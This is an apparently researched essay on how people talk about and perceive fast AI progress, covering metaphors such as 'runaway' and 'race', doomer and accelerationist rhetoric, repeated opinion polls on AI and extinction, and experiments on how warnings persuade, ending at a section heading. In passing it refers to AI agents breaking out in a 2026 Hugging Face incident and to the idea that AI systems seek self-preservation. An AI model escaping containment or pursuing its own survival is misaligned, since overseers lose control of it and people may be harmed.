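People often use several metaphors for fast AI progress together, although they imply different things.

| Word | Speed | Direction | Control | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Fast, because rivals are close | Towards a shared finish line | Each competitor can stop but fears losing | See whether companies hurry when a rival gains ground |
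| Out of control | No particular speed | Unpredictable | Nobody has it | Test whether people can stop or contain the systems |
| Brakes | Too fast for safety | Unchanged | Somebody could slow down | Compare progress with and without a pause |
| Runaway | Increasing by itself | Not chosen by anyone | Lost, or soon to be lost | Measure acceleration and find its cause |
| Accelerate | Too slow | Towards great benefits | People can choose to go faster | Measure what delays cost and what faster development risks |

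The pause letter of March 2023 combined two of these when it described labs in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could reliably control. Controlling the competition and controlling the systems are separate problems, because companies could race recklessly and still produce controllable systems, while a single cautious lab could build one that nobody understands. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are evidence about the competition, and the Hugging Face break-in is evidence about the systems.

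The word "race" also suggests a prize for whoever finishes first, but many people who warn about runaway AI deny there is one. The headline of Forster's 2026 report on Stuart Russell said that an AI "arms race" risks human extinction. If so, the winner could fare as badly as the losers, and the metaphor makes the contest sound more attractive than Russell intends.

The word "brakes" can make a promise sound like an action. Berkowitz's headline in September 2026 was that the most powerful chief executives were hitting the brakes, when they had only endorsed a slower pace. The word fits OpenAI's second pause, eight days later, much better.

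"Runaway" is the strongest term. In a runaway chemical reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. Calling AI progress runaway means claiming that it also speeds itself up, which is the feedback part of the no-brakes claim. Surprise at fast progress is weak evidence of such feedback. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that "things have accelerated unexpectedly", but steady exponential growth can give the same impression.

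*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) is a close reading of 31 texts, including the one that contains Bengio's remark. Most date from the year after ChatGPT's release. They include 13 texts by enthusiasts, 10 by people who feared catastrophe and 5 by critics of both. The enthusiasts and those who feared catastrophe agreed that AI was advancing fast and that people had to act at once, but disagreed about whether to speed it up or stop it.

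Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that such language presents AI as something that happens to people, who can then only react. This is a fair criticism of "runaway", which leaves out the people who pay for the computers and decide to train the next model. They also thought that models were still far from being human-like agents and that claims about speed were exaggerated. These technical objections have held up less well, given the Hugging Face break-in a year later.

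### Doomers, panic and effective accelerationism

Opponents of the warnings often use their own terms for the people giving them. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, from April 2023, Weiss-Blatt wrote that "instead of out-of-control AI, we have out-of-control panic". She listed criteria for an "AI doomer", including making up scenarios, having no evidence for them and asking for money to prevent them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion.

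Weiss-Blatt's definition of a doomer as someone who invents scenarios without evidence assumes much of what she wants to prove. It makes doomers wrong by definition, so the argument moves to whether a particular person is one. She excluded Gary Marcus because he did not meet every criterion. Others use the word for almost anyone who expects a catastrophe. A November 2023 TechCrunch headline, cited in *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), put "doomers" beside "decels", short for people who want to decelerate.

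In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023, Grady and Castro called the reaction to AI a familiar "tech panic". They told policymakers to "hit pause" on new AI rules until the hysteria faded, borrowing the warners' own language. This is partly a prediction that worry about AI would fade, which can be tested against polls.

"Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, often written e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has funded much of the work on AI risk. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen similarly wrote in 2023 that big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but should not be allowed to use exaggerated fears to win government protection from competitors.

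Accelerationists complain that regulation would hold AI back, so they must believe that regulation can slow its progress. They share this belief with campaigners for a pause, but not with people who consider AI unstoppable.

Some accelerationists argue that each year of delay puts another galaxy beyond humanity's reach. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written by safety researchers, tries to rebut them on their own terms by replying that extinction would put every galaxy beyond reach. With a billion equally valuable galaxies available, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion.

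The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it depends on delay making AI safer. An accelerationist can answer that waiting a year might achieve nothing or let someone less careful take the lead. The argument also leaves out people alive today who might die waiting for a cure that AI could have found. The camps mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is and what people would do with the extra time, and the slogans don't help answer either question.

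A third group objects to discussing the subject at all. A *Nature* editorial in 2023 called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked people to discuss present dangers instead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both. The editorial was right that priorities matter, because attention is limited, but the fact that one danger exists is not evidence against another.

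### Weiss-Blatt's account of an organized panic

Weiss-Blatt gives the most detailed account of the alarm as a panic that began, peaked and declined. Her account in Techdirt's *2023* (2023) starts in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Reporters were sceptical. The following year, she writes, the idea of human extinction from AI became one of the most prominent trends, and proposals for extreme regulation followed. She describes a top-down movement funded mainly by a few billionaires in effective altruism.

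A year later Techdirt published her account of the backlash. By then she put the movement's funding at $1.6 billion, spread over hundreds of organizations. More than 40% of that was a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute. The donation made the institute rich, but its size doesn't show how much anyone spent on spreading alarm. Accelerationism has wealthy supporters too, including investors who would profit from faster development.

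In her account, the campaigners then asked for too much. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 calculations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. Other groups proposed a limit of 10^25, a hundred times higher. Gabriele Mazzini, an architect of the European Union's AI Act, conceded that its rules might be too strict. California's safety bill failed, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less willing to listen.

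Llama 2 is her best evidence, because Meta released the model to the public and no catastrophe followed. A ban at that level would have blocked useful work for little or no gain in safety. But people may set a low limit as a precaution without predicting that every model above it would cause a disaster.

Her evidence for a decline in panic is weaker, because it mostly concerns laws and politicians. Campaigners can lose influence in Washington while the public becomes more worried. One reader replied to her article that the panic was, if anything, higher than before, but neither of them offered a measurement. The retreat of 2024 may have been brief. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which is also critical of the warnings, describes a "dramatic resurgence" of existential-risk claims in 2025, citing *AI 2027* and a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

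Weiss-Blatt had not softened her position by April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face break-in. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she accused a documentary of false balance for presenting Yudkowsky alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

That attack is evidence against treating loss of control as pure fantasy, but it is much weaker evidence for extinction. It doesn't show whether people panicked in 2023, which depends on the evidence they had then. Some of the boldest forecasts that Weiss-Blatt mocked also can't be judged yet. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, said in 2023 that he wasn't sure humanity would "get out of this decade", and the decade has more than three years left.

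## What repeated opinion polls show

Critics of the warnings thought that panic over AI had peaked in 2023 and then faded, while others believed the public was more frightened than ever. Polls can help settle this, but only if they ask similar groups of people the same question, in the same words, at different times. Long-running series of this kind are rare for AI, as Our World in Data points out, and most of the useful ones are American.

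### The jump of 2023

Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table gives the results from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
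| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and early August 2023, when the worried share grew by 14 points. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since. The latest survey had a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points, so those small changes could be due to chance.

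The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, probably before most people had tried it. GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction had all appeared by the August 2023 survey. People could have been reacting to the products, the warnings or both, and two surveys eight months apart aren't enough to tell which.

Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but later versions dropped the description (Pew Research Center, *Wave 195*, 2026). Pew also interviewed everyone online until June 2024 but now interviews some people by telephone. Neither change explains the jump, because the surveys just before and after it used the same wording and method.

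The three flat years are harder to interpret. Someone who felt slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified today would give the same answer both times, because the question measures the balance of people's feelings, not their strength. The question is also about daily life, so respondents may not think of extinction when they answer.

The steady total also hides large movements in opposite directions.

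| Age | More concerned in 2021 | In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults used to be the least worried group but are now more worried than their parents' generation.

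### Fear of extinction fell and came back

YouGov, a British polling company, asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

YouGov began the series soon after the pause letter, with a poll of 20,810 adults, and repeated the question in November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported the low figure from the end of 2024. Later YouGov polls (2025, 2026) show the recovery.

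The recent polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly four points, so the margin on the difference between two of them is about 5.7 points (√(4² + 4²)). The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is barely large enough to take seriously. The ten-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 and the nine-point rise from then to April 2026 are too large to be due to chance alone.

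Nirit Weiss-Blatt was therefore right that alarm declined in 2024, at least about extinction, and it did fade for a time, as Grady and Castro expected. But the fear returned to nearly its old level, and most of that rise had happened by June 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in. The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, but nothing in the polls connects it to the rise.

Other series have a similar dip. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. YouGov found that the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share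 with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so some of that rise came from people making up their minds.

Pew's total was the only measure that didn't show the dip, possibly because people who had stopped worrying about extinction still disliked having more AI in their daily lives. No pollster has followed the same individuals closely enough to check.

Americans' opinion of AI changed little in the first half of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same questions in February and March and again in June and July. The share of Americans with a negative view of AI went from 42% to 39%, even though Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its essay on AI that builds itself between the two surveys.

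### Jobs, electricity and extinction

A single figure for "concern about AI" combines fears that have changed quite differently. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that majority has grown, but workers' fear of losing their own jobs has grown much less.

| Worry | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% in August 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
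| Fewer US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| Workers who fear AI will make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 24% in May 2023 | 30% in March 2026 |
| Workers who fear for their own job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 35% in July 2023 | 36% in April 2026 |

YouGov's last figure hardly moved in three years, even while fear of extinction fell by ten points and then recovered. In April 2026, 2% of Americans said AI had cost them a job, hours or pay, and 74% said they knew nobody this had happened to. Most people seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own.

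Extinction worries far fewer people than other dangers. In the same poll, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 45% about the replacement of human jobs and 63% about misleading fake video and audio. Respondents were also concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, 57% of them very concerned and another 23% somewhat concerned. That item is closer to the warnings about runaway AI, but some respondents may have been thinking of rogue AI agents and others of a bank that lets a computer reject loan applications.

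Electricity is another, separate complaint. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

#### What young adults fear

The age gap in concern about extinction has also closed. In April 2023 YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and over. Three years later the figures were 43% for the younger group and 44% for the older. Each group contained only a few hundred people, so the margin of error in the later poll is perhaps seven points either way, but a 17-point fall among the young is still hard to attribute to chance.

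Young adults have therefore become more worried about AI in general and less worried that it will kill everyone. Worry about jobs may explain the difference. Pew found that the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and Gallup found a 13-point rise in a single year. Young Americans' recent pessimism about AI probably does not show that the extinction warnings reached them.

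### Why similar questions get different answers

In 2026, 39% of people polled by Gallup said AI does more harm than good, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll. The main reason for the gap is probably that Gallup lets people say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did. Quinnipiac offers only "more harm" or "more good", although people can decline to choose. Gallup also asks about society in general, while Quinnipiac asks about people's own day-to-day lives.

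The middle option seems to attract optimists in particular. In Gallup's survey, only 9% thought AI did more good than harm, and about four-fifths of those who took a side chose harm. In Quinnipiac's, 34% expected more good, and about three-fifths of those who took a side chose harm. A campaigner could quote either poll to make the public look more pessimistic. The polls agree much more closely on the trend. From 2025 to 2026, Gallup's figure rose by eight points and Quinnipiac's by eleven.

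Small changes of wording matter even more in questions about extinction. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans in an August YouGov survey of registered voters believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's polls that April and November found that fewer than half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Both results can be right, because a person can accept that something is possible without worrying about it. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since some people use it for a danger they think likely and others for one they think unlikely but terrible.

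In April 2023 YouGov added comparisons with other possible causes of human extinction, and AI ranked fifth of nine. Two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war, but a quarter were also concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about extinction from any cause, while 46% were concerned about extinction from AI. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from AI is included in extinction from any cause. Naming a cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine, so part of any such figure comes from how the question is worded.

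Critics complained that YouGov's first poll frightened people before asking about extinction, because an earlier question quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll that moved the pause question to the end and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%, so question order had little effect.

YouGov also tested three versions of a question about the pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it quoted the letter, and 60% when it quoted the letter and its critics. The first poll, days earlier, had found 69% support with the same wording that later got 61%. That eight-point drop was larger than any difference between the three versions. It could have come from the questions asked beforehand or from fading news about the letter.

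Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. YouGov surveys volunteers from its panel, then weights the answers to match the population in age, education, past votes and other respects. Pew and some others recruit people at random, which is slower and more expensive. Volunteers for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology, and weighting can't fully correct for that. If that bias is constant, it would distort the level of concern much more than the trend, so it makes more sense to compare YouGov's polls with one another than with Pew's.

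### Britain and the United States

International comparisons have the same problem. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April 2026, about two weeks after YouGov's American poll, and found that 41% were afraid of AI. In YouGov's poll, 23% of Americans described themselves as scared.

The two surveys don't show that Britons are nearly twice as frightened, because their questions differed. Britons agreed or disagreed with a statement that they were afraid of AI. Americans ticked any of ten feelings, including "cautious" and "concerned", which 54% and 47% chose, so those who were uneasy had several milder words to choose from.

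The questions about AI's overall effect allow a better comparison. In the United Kingdom, 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. In the United States, 31% expected its effects on society to be positive and 46% expected them to be negative. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 15 percentage points in both countries, and the main difference was that more Britons had no view. The wording still differs, so the exact match is partly coincidence, but these figures give no reason to think that Britons were much more pessimistic than Americans.

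### After the warnings of September 2026

Several pollsters ran surveys within three weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

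At the end of the month the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults recruited at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) added that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

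This is less of a change than it sounds. In January, eight months before Coxon resigned, a Fox News poll had already found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling. The two polls differ in their samples and wording, so the five-point gap could mean very little.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, had the most alarming headline. It found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "could potentially" make this statement easy to endorse, as "could someday" did in 2023, so the gap between this 73% and YouGov's 45% from April is not good evidence of a 28-point rise.

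Quinnipiac's repeated question is better evidence, and the answers hardly changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, down from 55% in March. The summer's break-ins, pauses and resignations seem to have barely changed what people expect for their own lives.

When the poll also asked which danger worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Of the respondents, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A requirement to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, had 86% support. These answers strongly favour restraint, but respondents gave up nothing by choosing them. Support might be lower if the questions mentioned higher prices, a delayed medical treatment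 or a Chinese lead.

YouGov found growing worry about AI. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar change in Britain after the same warnings.

None of these September polls can show whether the increase lasted. Both outcomes have precedents. The general unease that Pew measured in 2023 has persisted for three years, but the fear of extinction that YouGov measured that spring fell ten points in twenty months. Asking the repeated questions again after news coverage has turned to other subjects would provide much better evidence than another one-off poll.

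### Liberals and conservatives

Concern about extinction used to cross party lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026:

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, so concern among Americans as a whole had passed its 2023 level unless moderates had become much less concerned.

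The political gap in concern probably opened late. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about extinction, a difference well within the margin of error. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. Some liberals are not Democrats, so comparing this poll with one that grouped people by ideology can't date the split precisely. Earlier in 2026, a separate YouGov survey about technology in general had already found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were worried that a technology would end humanity.

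By late September, Democrats and Republicans also differed widely on other questions. The AP-NORC poll found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Economist poll, 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

President Trump may be part of the reason. He opposed slowing AI down, and people often judge an unfamiliar subject by where politicians they trust or distrust stand on it. Only 31% of Americans approved of his handling of AI. Senator Ted Cruz, by contrast, was alarmed by Coxon's posts, but a senator has a smaller audience than a president. Liberals may also have read more about the summer's break-ins, or been more willing to believe the worst of large companies. The polls don't distinguish between these explanations.

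A partisan split makes it harder to explain the rise in alarm as simply a response to evidence. If the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded people directly, some conservatives should have become more worried too, though they may have heard less about it or judged it less serious. The liberals' greater concern could still be justified, since people can reach a correct belief through party loyalty.

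Democrats and Republicans differ less on what the government should do about AI than on how worried to be. Labow reports that they were about equally likely to want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. When asked which party they trusted more on AI, 39% of respondents said they trusted neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans.

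## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

An experiment can isolate the effect of a warning by randomly assigning who reads it, whereas polls can't show whether new products or warnings caused the jump in worry about AI in 2023. Only a few such experiments exist for AI, and several of the best-known studies of warnings had no comparison group.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

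Critics have long complained that stories about extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

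One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing.

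| What people rated | First result | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| How serious immediate harms would be (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| How likely immediate harms are within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Average worry rose by 0.28 points on the five-point scale, as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one step and the rest had not changed their answers. Participants in June also answered on a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 and could have been due to chance.

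Some of these results could be due to chance, because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses that they had registered in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test. After they adjusted for this, only the two effects on existential harm and the 0.18 in the second row remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

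The capability question was also vague. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so someone who became convinced that AI *could* end humanity might give a higher answer even if they didn't think it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

The evidence that warnings do not distract individual readers from other dangers is good. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a legislature has to choose which bill to debate first. Many critics mainly feared that warnings would distract regulators, and an experiment on newspaper readers cannot settle whether they do.

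### Before and after an article

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of the risk, measured larger effects with a weaker method. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Alexia Georgiadis asked 500 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, showed them an article or video, and asked again. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

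In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Items from The Economist and CNN raised it most and those from Fox News least, possibly because more participants trusted the first two. With only 50 people per item, the ranking is rough.

Neither study had a control group. People who answer a question, watch a frightening video and then see the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments gave participants no earlier answer of their own to compare with, which is one reason to trust their smaller effects more.

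### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

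Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median is misleadingly large because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. Most participants (61%) did not change their answer.

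| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before. The four groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates moved further. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The fall among experts is based on two people and could easily be due to chance.

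Part of this pattern may be due to when the survey was given. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just found the talk a revelation might decide they had known very little beforehand.

Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if each change was equally likely to go up or down. That is strong evidence of an upward shift among attendees, but it doesn't show the cause. Soares's arguments may have persuaded people. They may also have felt pressure from a sympathetic audience, as the paper acknowledges, or thought harder the second time. Randomly assigning some of the people who wanted to attend to a talk on another subject would have helped to separate these explanations.

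The participants were also self-selected. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll, so the same talk might not persuade a hostile audience. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate how persuasive the talk was. Soares also helped evaluate his own talk, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the study.

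### Warning the experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a rare randomized test on people who work in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading stage. Each read either a neutral WIRED article or one of three warnings, by Stuart Russell, computer scientist Bill Joy or former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

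Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. With only about 22 people per text, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found among the public. Participants rated Russell's passage the most convincing. One complained that the text they had read extrapolated "naively from a graph".

The result complicates the Harvard pattern. Most of these experts knew machine learning well but little about safety research. Of the whole group, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. If people unfamiliar with an argument were always easy to persuade, Field should have seen the experts' views shift more. Perhaps experts who are new to an argument still have professional reasons to resist it, or perhaps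 people who attend a book talk are unusually ready to change their minds.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings might lead people to act, for example by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans short messages from a set of 18, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

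Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest, behind inequality and mental health. Even among adults under 25, existential risk ranked fourth of six.

The researchers, Trippenbach and Scala, are campaigners with an interest in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger rules for AI, and their paper recommends the kind of campaign they favour. But they also consider extinction a real risk and write that early warnings about it moved them, so the result went against their own experience.

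A more important limitation is that people had to choose between messages, so something had to come last even if every message worked. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written line could have lowered the average for existential risk, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. But the strong version of this argument, that most people will dismiss warnings of extinction, doesn't fit the small increase in belief that Hoes and Gilardi found. Ten months after the paper appeared, Coxon's blunt warning of extinction reached a very large audience, though viewing a post shows much less commitment than signing a petition.

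### What false alarms do to the next warning

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Most research on it concerns the weather, particularly tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

The evidence from actual tornadoes is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher share of false alarms, even after accounting for tornado strength and how much notice people got. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a severe storm. They found that the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher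 (e^(−0.020 × 10) ≈ 0.82).

People barely noticed the false alarms. Almost two-thirds of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, and these ratings did not predict how they acted. People seem unlikely to lose faith because of errors they don't remember, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about it.

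Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people there took action. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to heed the next warning and 38% said they would second-guess it. They also expected to feel relieved and grateful, and no angrier than during the warning itself. But these answers are people's predictions of their own reactions, and warnings were so unreliable across the region that few counties had accurate warnings to compare against.

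*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a randomized game, which avoids the problem of comparing different places. Participants in Britain received 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For nine seasons, some received forecasts with too many warnings, about 57% of them false, while about 28% of the control group's warnings were false. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast.

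People who had experienced more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, but this cry-wolf effect was small. The probability stated in the forecast mattered much more than past errors. Another group, whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons, paid more for protection whether or not they received a warning.

Warnings generally seem to work better when they state a probability, as PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reported from experiments by LeClerc and Joslyn. If no storm comes, a warning that gave a 30% chance of one can remain more credible than a warning that said a storm was coming.

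### From tornadoes to AI

People probably discount AI warnings too when the source has often been wrong, but the size of the effect can't be carried over because the warnings are so different. A tornado warning comes from one official source and names a place and a time, so everyone soon knows whether it was right. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and most have no date. Seven years after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, people still dispute whether that was a false alarm.

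Rare disasters make the problem worse. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated flood warnings and found that the cry-wolf effect mattered most in well-protected communities that seldom flood. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would survive to credit a correct warning. Even if Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade were exactly right, there would be a 90% chance that the decade passed without extinction, in which case many people would call his warning a false alarm.

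Smaller incidents can still build or damage trust. The Hugging Face break-in resembles a missed alarm for anyone who had thought AI agents were safely contained, and in the weather game missed alarms made people more careful. But if by September 2027 no swarm of agents has come close to doing the damage Amodei fears, people may trust his next warning less. Being open about mistakes could limit that loss of trust, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023).

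Researchers could cheaply test the effect for AI by telling a random half of participants about the GPT-2 affair before showing everyone the same new warning.

### Months of warnings, and what people do

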